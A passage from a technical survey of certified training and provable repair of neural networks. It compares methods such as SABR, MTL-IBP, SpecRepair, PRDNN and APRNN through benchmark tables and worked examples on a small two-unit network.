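Continuity is one of them. CROWN gives an unstable unit's lower line slope 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and slope 1 otherwise. Suppose a unit's input ranges from l = −1 to u = 1. The slope is 0, so the lower limit on the unit's output is 0. If a tiny change in a weight raises u to 1.001, the slope becomes 1 and the lower limit on the output drops to −1. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. In measurements on a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN's bounds had more discontinuities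 than those of the other relaxations.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how much the bounds can change when the weights change slightly. DeepZ's bounds are continuous and fairly tight, but they became highly sensitive very early in training, and training with them worked poorly. Interval bounds are continuous and change more smoothly.

This account fits the measurements, but the rule has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and one backward linear pass for the output, so its bounds are tighter than those from intervals alone. After Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, compared with 55.99% for intervals. It also classified more unaltered images correctly. The method can shift weight from the tighter bounds to plain intervals as training proceeds. At 2/255 the best settings kept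 more weight on the tighter bounds at the end, while at 8/255 they moved almost entirely to intervals. Others have tried to smooth the loss so that training can use tight relaxations, but according to CTBench, intervals remained the most effective basis for training.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

The best recent methods rely only partly on interval bounds and leave the proof to a stronger verifier afterwards. SABR, published in 2023, runs an attack, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the input the attack finds. The box's radius is a fixed fraction of ε, and SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the ε-ball.

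Suppose the attack on the small network at ε = 0.6 ends at (0.6, 0.05) and the fraction is 0.1. The small box then has radius 0.06, with x1 between 0.48 and 0.60 and x2 between −0.01 and 0.11. The hidden units are at most 0.71 and 0.61, so the bound on the margin is −0.32, much closer to the true value of −0.2 than the full interval bound of −1.4. Training until the small-box bound reached zero would lower w to about 0.76 and give a true radius of 0.66.

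MTL-IBP, published in 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

loss = (1 − α)·(loss at the attack's input) + α·(interval loss).

In the small network, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.88. The method reduces to adversarial training at α = 0 and to interval training at α = 1. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins instead of the losses.

These losses are not upper bounds on the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. SABR's small box may miss a counterexample elsewhere in the ball, and a small α gives little weight to the only part of MTL-IBP's loss that is a sound bound. Training with these losses still works because branch and bound can verify many balls that interval bounds cannot, as long as training has kept the network simple enough.

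Two methods from 2026 add a second network, called a teacher, which has the same architecture and has been trained on attacks, so it is accurate but hard to verify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to produce values similar to the teacher's just before the last layer, and also minimises the CC-IBP loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network on attacked inputs to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, and adds an interval loss.

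Melis and colleagues also varied the weight of the interval loss on TinyImageNet from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply, so putting less emphasis on the bounds can increase the number of proofs, but only up to a point.

### Clean and certified accuracy

The table gives the percentage of unaltered test images classified correctly, followed by the certified accuracy. All networks except SortNet use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional ReLU network.

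| Training | Results from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mao and colleagues | 91.27 / not measured | 91.27 / not measured | 47.96 / not measured |
| PGD attacks | Mao and colleagues | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| Intervals | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
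| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
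| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Mao and colleagues used the verifier MN-BaB, and De Palma used OVAL with at most 600 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues used the same tool for AD-CERT. The SortNet figures come from the original SortNet paper. The seven-layer network from the 2026 competition, described earlier, did better than all of these on both measures at 2/255.

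The "about 0" entries are based on very little data. Mao and colleagues tried only the first ten images and proved none of them robust within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma's attack-trained TinyImageNet network reached 17.4% on 500 images. At that rate, all ten images would fail about one time in seven.

Progress has been uneven. At a radius of 8/255, training with plain interval bounds comes within one percentage point of every later ReLU method in certified accuracy. SortNet, which is built so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, has much higher certified accuracy at this radius but lower accuracy at the smaller radii. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

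Many of the other differences are too small to rank the methods. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds, found standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points, and treat only larger differences as significant. Tuning can also affect certified accuracy more than the choice of method does. Using the same teacher and code for both methods, Melis and colleagues measured certified accuracy at 2/255 of 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks average 64.43%, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might reduce the gap.

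The figures are probably also too high for new data. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by test-set results, as is common. When they tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, every method did worse on the test set at 2/255. Anyone who retrains a network for use should therefore keep a separate set of images for the final measurement.

### How much accuracy the proof costs

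Compared with ordinary training, MTL-IBP in CTBench loses about 12 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 37 at 8/255, and 12 on TinyImageNet. The row for PGD attacks helps to separate the cost of resisting attacks from the cost of being provable:

| Step | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary training to PGD attacks | 2.6 | 12.6 | 1.2 |
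| From PGD attacks to MTL-IBP | 9.9 | 24.4 | 10.8 |

Most of the loss comes with the second step. At the smaller radii, the attack-trained networks achieve this without giving up accuracy elsewhere. At 2/255, the PGD network withstands attacks on 72.41% of the test images and the MTL-IBP network on 67.69%. At 8/255, the two are almost equal, at 35.93% and 36.02%, although the best adversarial method in CTBench reaches 42.48%. The comparison may favor the attack-trained networks, because some images that withstand attacks may still have undiscovered counterexamples.

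Training with a teacher network recovers some of the lost accuracy on TinyImageNet, where CC-Dist is only about four points below ordinary training. A stronger verifier could not help much. For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the share of images that withstand attacks is only 0.6 percentage points higher than the share proved robust, and at 2/255 the gap is 3.3 points.

On easier tasks, training on verified bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained with MTL-IBP classifies 99.18% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and has a certified accuracy of 98.37%.

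The best method therefore depends on the desired balance between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that at small radii, SABR generally did best when clean accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. At a radius of 8/255, training with plain interval bounds and CROWN-IBP were competitive at the higher clean accuracies.

### Training until the property is proved

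A repair must succeed on every region listed in its specification, not only on average. *ART* (abstraction refinement-guided training; Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) integrates verification into training so that the finished network satisfies a stated property by construction. An abstraction here is a set of inputs for which the method computes bounds together, and refinement splits it into smaller sets to get tighter bounds.

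The method minimises two losses, one for accuracy on the data and one for the property. The second loss is zero only when the bounds prove the property on every piece of the input region, so a network trained to zero loss comes with a proof. If some pieces remain unproved, the method splits the ones that are hardest to prove and continues training.

The small network shows how splitting reduces the change that training has to make. Cut the square of radius 0.6 into horizontal strips of equal height and compute interval bounds on each one:

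| Strips | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Largest w proved | True robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.417 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.556 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 0.741 | 0.675 |

With two strips, intervals do as well as the triangle relaxation did on the whole square. More strips bring w closer to the exact limit of 0.833. Vertical strips would not help, because the one on the right-hand edge would still contain both right-hand corners and its bound would stay at 2.4.

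As in branch and bound, splitting inputs is practical for the ACAS Xu networks but not for images. If training doesn't bring the property loss to zero, either because no suitable weights exist or because gradient descent doesn't find them, the network isn't guaranteed to satisfy the property.

### Listed balls and new inputs

When an ART run completes, the network is guaranteed to meet its specification in every listed region, but not in the rest of the input space. Certified accuracy is measured only on test images. If it is 64%, a similar share of new images of the same kind will probably be certified, but we can't predict which ones from that figure.

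A guarantee for a new input requires running the verifier on the ball around that input. The verifier can prove that the network gives the whole ball one class, but not that the class is correct, because the true label is usually unknown.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of change used in the specification. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption that the networks had not seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training often helped, but not with changes in brightness.

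After retraining for a repair, each listed ball needs its own check, even if it was in the training data. If a ball remains unproved, switching to another certified training method often won't help. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained with a different method for MNIST at radius 0.3. Of the 10,000 test images, 820 lacked a proof for at least one network, and 452 of these lacked a proof for all six. If the networks had failed independently, almost no images would have lacked a proof for all six.

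## Repair in a loop of counterexamples

Certified training changes the network first and checks the listed balls afterwards. A counterexample loop uses the checks to direct the changes. It repeats these steps:

1. Run a verifier on every listed ball, and stop if it proves all of them.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexamples it found to a list.
3. Change the weights so that the network classifies every input on the list correctly, then return to step 1.

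Step 3 is a pointwise repair, so it guarantees nothing about the other points in the ball. Only the last verification proves robustness, and it must cover all the balls with the same final weights. Old counterexamples stay on the list so that a later repair cannot bring back an error that an earlier repair removed.

### The loop on the small network

We repair the network at ε = 0.6 by changing only w1 and w2, the weights that class B's score gives to the two hidden units. Both start at 1. In each round, we make the smallest change to the original weights that corrects all the counterexamples found so far.

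| Verification | w1 | w2 | Smallest margin | Counterexample | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2·w1 ≤ 1 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 1 | −0.2 | (0.6, −0.6) | 1.2·w2 ≤ 1 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 | none | |

The first correction does not change the smallest margin, so a round can remove a counterexample without bringing the property closer to holding. After the second correction, both weights are 5/6, and the verifier proves that the property holds on the whole square, although the repair corrected only two points.

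This is also the smallest change to w1 and w2 that works for the whole square, because any such change must correct the two corners, and no smaller change corrects both. Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove more generally in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that if every round minimises a given objective for its list of counterexamples and the loop ends, the result minimises that objective for the full specification.

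### SpecRepair

Running a complete verifier in every round can take hours, so a practical loop can use a faster method to search for counterexamples and run the verifier only at the end. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that works this way. The tool passes the margin to a general-purpose global optimiser, which treats the network as a black box and searches for the lowest value in the ball. The optimiser could stop at the first negative margin, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that continuing to the minimum led to more successful repairs.

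SpecRepair then resumes training from the current weights θ with the loss

loss(θ) + Σ μi · max(0, −margin(xi, θ)),

where the sum runs over the counterexamples. The first term is the network's original training loss, which protects accuracy. The second is zero once every counterexample has a margin of at least zero. Each penalty weight μi starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training ends with xi still wrong. If the original training data are unavailable, the tool can train on random inputs with the original network's outputs as targets.

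The small network shows the effect of doubling μ when (0.6, 0.6) is the only counterexample and (w1 − 1)² stands in for the training loss. The penalty is μ·max(0, 1.2·w1 − 1). With μ = 1/16, the total is lowest at w1 = 0.9625, where class B still scores higher by 0.155. Doubling μ moves the minimum to 0.925, then to 0.85, and at μ = 1/2 it reaches 5/6, which corrects the point. Larger values of μ leave the minimum there, because the penalty is zero at 5/6 and below.

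When the search finds no more counterexamples, SpecRepair runs ERAN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with integer programming. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the search missed, the loop resumes, but one call to ERAN is usually enough.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools. nRepair, from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but gives no guarantee, so they checked its results with ERAN. Minimal modification, described below, timed out on every ACAS Xu network. They could not test it on the image tasks because its solver failed to produce counterexamples, so it is not in the table. Each image task was to repair a network on one ball of radius 0.03.

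| Networks | Tool | Repaired | Median accuracy afterwards (%) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SpecRepair | 100 of 100 | 96.0 | 164 |
| MNIST | nRepair | 84 of 100 | 97.3 | 36 |
| MNIST | DL2 | 10 of 100 | 91.9 | 18,839 |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecRepair | 88 of 100 | 69.6 | 4,270 |
| CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 of 100 | 61.8 | 26,724 |
| ACAS Xu | SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5 | 573 |
| ACAS Xu | nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6 | 10 |
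| ACAS Xu | DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4 | 10,841 |

The MNIST network classified 97.8% of test images correctly before the repair, so SpecRepair lowered its accuracy by almost two percentage points when correcting a single ball. Repairing ten balls at once succeeded in all ten trials but lowered the median accuracy to 93.1%. With 25 balls, three of four trials succeeded. nRepair did not repair any of these groups. The CIFAR-10 network started at only 58.6%, so repair made it more accurate, probably because it also continued the network's training.

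For ACAS Xu, accuracy means agreement with the original network on random inputs. Of SpecRepair's eight failures, six were timeouts after three hours and two were "unknown" results from ERAN. nRepair was much faster and repaired one more network, but it changed the scores by almost 2,000 on average, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair.

The median also hides one very odd result, in which a network repaired by SpecRepair agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. Unless the figure is an error, the original network's best two scores must have been very close on most inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter later got 14.5% again for this network with SpecRepair's search, but 99.5% when a verifier supplied the counterexamples. Two repairs proven to satisfy the same specification can therefore behave very differently on other inputs.

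### Asking a verifier for the new weights

Training may fail to correct the network on all the listed counterexamples even if suitable weights exist, and it doesn't find the smallest change to the weights. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems by expressing the search for a weight change as a verification query.

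The repair query treats changes to the weights of one layer as the unknowns, instead of the input as in an ordinary verification query. The input is fixed to the counterexample, so the values entering that layer are constants and its weighted sums depend linearly on the unknown changes. The changes can therefore serve as the inputs of a new network, which consists of the changed layer and everything after it.

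For the small network, suppose only the four first-layer weights may change, by e1 to e4. At (0.6, 0.6), class A wins or ties if

ReLU(1.2 + 0.6·e1 + 0.6·e2) + ReLU(0.6·e3 + 0.6·e4) ≤ 1.

The verifier searches for changes between −δ and δ that satisfy this condition. If it finds some, they are the repair. If it proves that none exist, no change to this layer within that range can correct the point. A binary search then finds the smallest δ that allows a repair. In this example, no repair exists at δ = 0.1 but one exists at 0.2, and the search narrows towards 1/6, where e1 and e2 are both −1/6.

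The method changes only one layer because unknowns in different layers would multiply each other. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the idea to several layers. The query contains one copy of the new network for each counterexample, all with the same unknowns, so it soon becomes large. If only the last layer may change and the ℓ∞ norm measures the change, the query has no ReLUs and linear programming can solve it.

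Goldberger and colleagues put this step into a loop to repair one of the ACAS Xu networks, changing only its last layer. Each of the three modifications altered one or two weights by at most about 0.003. They stopped the loop before it finished, after several days, during the verification that followed the third modification. The counterexamples were far apart, so the violation was probably not confined to a small region.

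A second experiment tested how well minimal changes preserve accuracy in an MNIST classifier with 150 hidden units and 100 watermarks, which are unusual inputs that a network's owner trains it to classify with secret labels. The experiment changed the network's output on chosen watermarks by altering the last layer as little as possible. Accuracy on ordinary digits started at 97%. Changing one output with the smallest ℓ∞ change lowered it to 87% on average, changing five lowered it to 59%, and changing 25 lowered it to below 10%, no better than guessing. With the smallest ℓ1 change for one watermark, accuracy was 94% on average but only 56% in the worst case.

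Watermarks are meant to be hard to remove, so correcting a natural image may do less damage. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on parameter distance alone. The ℓ∞ solution changed nearly all of the 1,500 weights in the layer, and the ℓ1 solution could change a single weight by about 35. Neither calculation used any ordinary digit images, whereas SpecRepair's loss includes the training data.

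### One query for weights and inputs together

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* replaces the loop of counterexamples with a single formula, which it gives to an SMT solver. The formula is true if some values of the chosen weights give the correct class for every input in the ball, so any solution the solver finds is guaranteed to hold for the whole ball.

The formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so it needs a solver for nonlinear arithmetic. Z3, the solver used, relies on an algorithm whose running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The test networks were therefore tiny, with two inputs, two classes, and 22 or 162 parameters, and each attempt was limited to ten minutes. Only a few parameters could change at a time, such as one weight and one bias in the first trial.

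The formula also doesn't favour small changes. For the small network at ε = 0.6, w1 = w2 = 0 is as good a solution as 5/6, although the network then assigns every input to class A. To prevent such results, the framework adds soft constraints, of which the solver must satisfy at least a chosen number. The simplest ones keep the correct class at selected training points. Others preserve the original network's class in each cell of a grid over the input space, or in cells around sample points. Satisfying a soft constraint that (2, 0) stays in class B, for example, would require w1 + w2 > 1/2, which rules out the zero solution.

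In the first trial, a repair without soft constraints moved the class boundaries a long way. Adding the classes of the four training points as soft constraints preserved part of the original boundaries. In a later test, adding more points generally brought the boundaries closer to the original ones, though not steadily.

### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter treat repair as robust optimisation, which minimises an objective subject to a constraint that must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity, in this case the input. Each round of the loop solves the problem with the constraint imposed at finitely many inputs, then looks for the input at which the solution violates the constraint most.

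The loop provably ends for linear models, including linear regression and linear support vector machines, when the input region is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A linear model's smallest margin over such a region always occurs at a corner. The verifier can't return a corner that is already on the list, because the last change corrected it. Each round therefore adds a new corner, and the region has only finitely many. A similar proof covers a single ReLU or sigmoid unit on a box. As any one input increases, the unit's output either never falls or never rises, so moving each input to one end of its range leads to a corner that is at least as bad as the original point.

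The small network has two hidden units, but the same argument works as long as w1 and w2 are non-negative, because the network's smallest margin in the square is then at a corner. If the verifier always returns corners, the loop needs at most four counterexamples. For a 784-pixel image the limit is 2⁷⁸⁴, so the loop must still end, but the limit is too large to guarantee that it ends in a practical amount of time.

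In a general network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the ball and move whenever the weights change. Boetius, Leue and Sutter could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends for neural networks on bounded input sets, which include norm balls.

They do show that it can run forever on an unbounded set. One of their examples has a single parameter θ and requires

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x,

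with ReLU(−θ) as the cost. Suppose θ starts at 0. The verifier returns x = 0, where the left-hand side is 0. Raising θ to 1 corrects this at no cost, but then x = 1 is a counterexample, and θ = 2 leads to x = 2. A solution exists at θ = −1, and the loop moves further from it in every round.

### Worst counterexamples and first counterexamples

These termination proofs assume that the verifier returns the input with the smallest margin. Most verifiers instead return the first counterexample they find. Boetius, Leue and Sutter show that the loop may then never end, even for a linear model on a bounded interval.

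The small network can fail in the same way. Suppose an early-stopping verifier returns (0.525, 0.525), then (0.5375, 0.5375), and so on, each time halving the remaining distance to (0.55, 0.55). The point (t, t) requires w1 ≤ 1/(2t), so the smallest correction lowers w1 to 0.952, then to 0.930, and so on towards 0.909. Each new point is a valid counterexample, but w1 never reaches the 0.833 that the square requires.

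Correcting each counterexample with a spare margin prevents this. Suppose every correction gives all listed points a margin of at least τ > 0, while the verifier still looks for points with margins below zero. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance for all weights that the repair can reach, then each new counterexample is more than τ/L away from every old one. A ball can contain only finitely many such points, so the loop must end if every correction succeeds. With τ = 0.01 in the small network, an early-stopping verifier can return at most 19 points on the diagonal. In general, though, the limit on the number of counterexamples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The argument also doesn't settle the open question above, which assumes neither a spare margin nor a limit on the weights.

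Boetius, Leue and Sutter compared the two kinds of verifier by running ERAN in one mode that searches for the worst counterexample and another that stops early. Both used SpecRepair's training to change the weights. The tests included 34 ACAS Xu networks and 50 repairs of a small MNIST network, each for 25 balls of radius 0.03. Repair with the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds, but each search took longer, and the early-stopping mode was faster overall in most cases. The early-stopping mode completed every repair in both groups, while the other completed about 82% of the ACAS Xu repairs and 96% of the MNIST ones and ran out of time on the rest. Median accuracy was nearly the same in both modes, and on MNIST it did not fall below the original network's 97%.

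They observed no endless loops in either mode. SpecRepair's training step asked for a spare margin of 10⁻⁴, which may have helped.

In 70% of the MNIST repairs, the fastest method was to run a gradient attack first and call the early-stopping verifier only when the attack found nothing. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and could find worse violations. On ACAS Xu, the same attack rarely found counterexamples. SpecRepair's search worked there, but it sometimes led to more repair rounds or slowed the final verification.

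### Failures to watch for

- **Endless counterexamples.** The list keeps growing while the smallest margin hardly improves. Correcting to a larger τ, or asking for the worst counterexample every few rounds, can break the pattern.
- **No weights that correct the whole list.** In the 2023 tests, about a tenth of the repairs of a 20-unit collision detector failed, in some cases because training could not correct every counterexample. This need not mean that a repair is impossible. For 100 linear regression models, an exact solver found a repair for 72, while SpecRepair, limited to two rounds, managed 58.
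- **Forgotten accuracy.** Measuring accuracy on held-out data after every round shows when the repair starts to damage other inputs, and saving the weights each time makes it possible to go back.
- **Verifier timeouts.** After an "unknown" verdict, the loop has nothing to correct. A longer time limit or a smaller radius may help. If neither does, some rounds of certified training may.

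## Computing new weights with linear programs

The counterexample loop relies on training to correct the listed inputs, and training can miss a repair that exists. A linear programming solver avoids this problem because it either finds the smallest change that meets the constraints or proves that none exists, and it does so in polynomial time. Linear programming requires the network's outputs to be linear in the weights that may change. This is true of the last layer, since no ReLU follows it, but not of the hidden layers.

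### Why outputs are not linear in hidden weights

The small network's second hidden unit computes ReLU(x1 − c·x2), where c is originally 1. With that weight, the unit is off on the input (0.3, 0.8), and class B scores 1.1. Lowering c doesn't change the score until c reaches 0.375. Below that value, the unit is on and the score is 1.4 − 0.8c, which rises as c falls.

The bend appears because the weight determines both the value that the unit passes on and the inputs at which the unit is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. In a deeper network, changing one layer can switch many later units on or off, and each switch adds another bend. Repairing even a single layer is NP-hard in general.

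### Separating the states from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, uses two copies of the network's weights. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on, while the value channel computes the output. A unit in the value channel passes its input on unchanged if the matching unit in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the two copies are identical, the two-channel network computes the same function as the original.

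PRDNN edits only the value channel. At (0.3, 0.8), the second unit now stays off for any new c, so class B's score stays at 1.1. At (0.6, 0.2), the unit stays on and contributes 0.6 − 0.2c, even if this is negative. Because the units' on/off states are fixed, the output at each input is linear in the weights of any one layer. As in Goldberger and colleagues' method, only one layer can change at a time.

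Each listed input then adds a few rows to a linear program. At the counterexample (0.6, 0.05), both hidden units are on and class B scores 1.2. If d1 to d4 are the changes to the four hidden-layer weights, class A wins or ties when

1.2 + 0.6·d1 + 0.05·d2 + 0.6·d3 + 0.05·d4 ≤ 1.

The coefficients are the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. The smallest ℓ1 change lowers either of the two weights on x1 by 1/3. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the value channel uses the tangent line at the activation channel's input, so pointwise repair works for them too.

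If the program has a solution, PRDNN returns the smallest repair of the chosen layer in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. If it has no solution, no change to that layer of the separated network meets the specification, though an ordinary network might still have a repair in the same layer. For example, suppose the point (−0.3, 0.1) should belong to class B. Both hidden units are off at that point, so no edit to the hidden layer of the value channel can raise B's score above 0. In the ordinary network, changing the first unit to ReLU(−4·x1 + x2) turns it on and gives B a score of 1.3.

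### Why the vertices are enough

PRDNN can repair a whole region because its edits never move the linear regions, which the activation channel determines. The repaired network is still affine within each linear region, so its smallest margin there is at a vertex, as for the linear models in the previous section. The property therefore holds throughout the ball exactly when it holds at the vertices of every linear region inside the ball, and these vertices are again a finite list of points.

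In the small network at ε = 0.6, the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 are the diagonals of the square. They cut it into four triangles:

| Triangle | Units on | Corners besides (0, 0) | Constraints on the output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6) | 1.2·w1 ≤ 1 and 1.2·w2 ≤ 1 |
| Top | first | (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) | 1.2·w1 ≤ 1 |
| Bottom | second | (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.2·w2 ≤ 1 |
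| Left | neither | (−0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6) | none |

The triangles have five distinct vertices, and class B scores 0 at three of them. The other two give the binding constraints, so w1 and w2 can each be at most 0.833. The smallest change sets both to this value. The counterexample loop reached the same weights, but here solving one linear program both finds the repair and proves it correct. The argument also holds for negative weights.

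When PRDNN edits a hidden layer, it has to check a shared vertex once for each region that touches it, because the repaired function can jump at the border. The earlier requirement that (0.3, 0.8) must stay in class B rules out any repair of the output layer, but PRDNN can edit the hidden layer instead. One solution changes the first unit's value to 0.4·x1 + 1.2·x2 and the second's to 0.833·(x1 − x2). Class B then scores 1.08 at the protected point and at most 1 in the square. At the shared vertex (0.6, −0.6), its score is 1 when computed for the bottom triangle and 0.52 when computed for the right one.

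The number of vertices limits the method. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite results suggesting that a network with m units divides an n-dimensional region into on the order of mⁿ linear regions. With 300 units, that is about 90,000 in two dimensions and 2.4 trillion in five, ignoring constant factors. Their software can compute the linear regions for large networks along a line and for medium-sized ones on a plane, but a full ball around an image has far too many dimensions.

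### PRDNN on photographs, foggy digits and ACAS Xu

In a pointwise test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, a convolutional network with 727,626 parameters, on nine classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. The network was right on 93.6% of the standard validation images but on only 18.6% of 752 natural photographs that often fool such classifiers. They repaired each of ten layers separately and compared the layer that had the lowest drawdown with two settings of ordinary fine-tuning:

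| Images to correct | Drawdown, PRDNN (points) | Drawdown, fine-tuning (points) | Time, PRDNN (minutes) | Time, fine-tuning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 and 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.5 and 9.4 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 | 2.8 | 12 and 27 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 and 11.1 | 4.8 | 34 and 69 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 | 8.5 | 82 and 153 |

Both methods corrected every listed image. The comparison somewhat favours PRDNN, because Sotoudeh and Thakur chose its best layer using the same 500 or so images on which they measured drawdown. Trying all ten layers in sequence took more than four hours for the largest set. For two of the layers, provably no repair could correct all 752 images, and the attempt on another timed out. Repairing later layers generally caused less drawdown.

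The fog experiment described earlier gives fine-tuning a better result. For 100 lines from clean to foggy digits, PRDNN had to constrain 16,024 vertices:

| Method | Drawdown (points) | Gain on other foggy digits (points) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 656 |
| PRDNN, last layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 |

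With the better learning rate, fine-tuning generalised more than either repair and had less drawdown than the last-layer repair. PRDNN's advantages here are that its guarantee covers every amount of fog along the 100 lines and that it has no learning rate to tune.

For ACAS Xu, the property covered a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The property also allowed either of two advisories. A linear program cannot express "or", so at each vertex they required whichever of the two the original network scored higher.

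The repair took 21 seconds and covered more than 150,000 vertices. The linear program had a solution only for the last layer. The network's output stayed correct on all 5,466 test points where it had been correct before, and the repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices. The other 290 remained wrong, so the repair did not establish the property on the whole region. Goldberger and colleagues were attempting that harder task with their loop, which ran for days on the same network without finishing.

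### Keeping the original architecture

A PRDNN repair of a hidden layer produces a separated network, which ordinary software and verifiers may not support. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, which changes only the parameters of the original network. It adds constraints to the linear program that keep units from switching on or off at the listed inputs. If a unit is on at a listed input, its new weighted sum there must be at least zero, and if it is off, the sum must be negative. Under these constraints, the output is linear in the weights of one layer and in the biases of that layer and all later ones.

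At (0.6, 0.05) in the small network, lowering the first unit's weight on x1 to 2/3 gives that unit a weighted sum of 0.45. The unit stays on, so APRNN can make the same repair as PRDNN and return an ordinary network. But the constraints rule out any repair that requires switching a unit on or off, so the layer may have a repair even when the linear program has no solution.

APRNN requires each neuron to have the same on/off state at every vertex of a region. The network is then affine on the whole region, so checking the region's own vertices is enough. If the original network is not affine there, APRNN first changes earlier layers to make it so, while changing the outputs as little as possible, and then repairs a later layer.

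Correcting the vertices without removing the bends can fail. In an example from the paper, a network with one input must output at most 0.4 for inputs between 1.5 and 3. Repairing the two endpoints brings the outputs there to 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at input 2 is 0.532.

Removing the bends can change the network more than the property requires. To make the small network affine on the square of radius 0.6, we could lower both hidden biases from 0 to just below −1.2, so that both units are off throughout the square. The changed network satisfies the property, but it assigns the input (1, 0) to A, while the original assigned it to B by 2 to 1. Listing the four triangles as separate regions would avoid this problem, because the network is already affine on each one, but we would have to compute the triangles first, as PRDNN does.

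Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is more efficient and scalable than PRDNN, and generalises better, on MNIST, ImageNet and ACAS Xu networks. It can repair large image classifiers such as VGG19 and ResNet152. Its running time is polynomial in the number of vertices, but a d-dimensional box has 2ᵈ vertices. The 16-dimensional region on which Ma and colleagues found APRNN slow has 65,536 vertices.

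### Limits that depend on the new weights

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents a tool, PREPARED, that avoids vertices. It computes lower and upper limits for each unit, as interval bound propagation does, but the weights are unknown, so the limits are also variables in the linear program.

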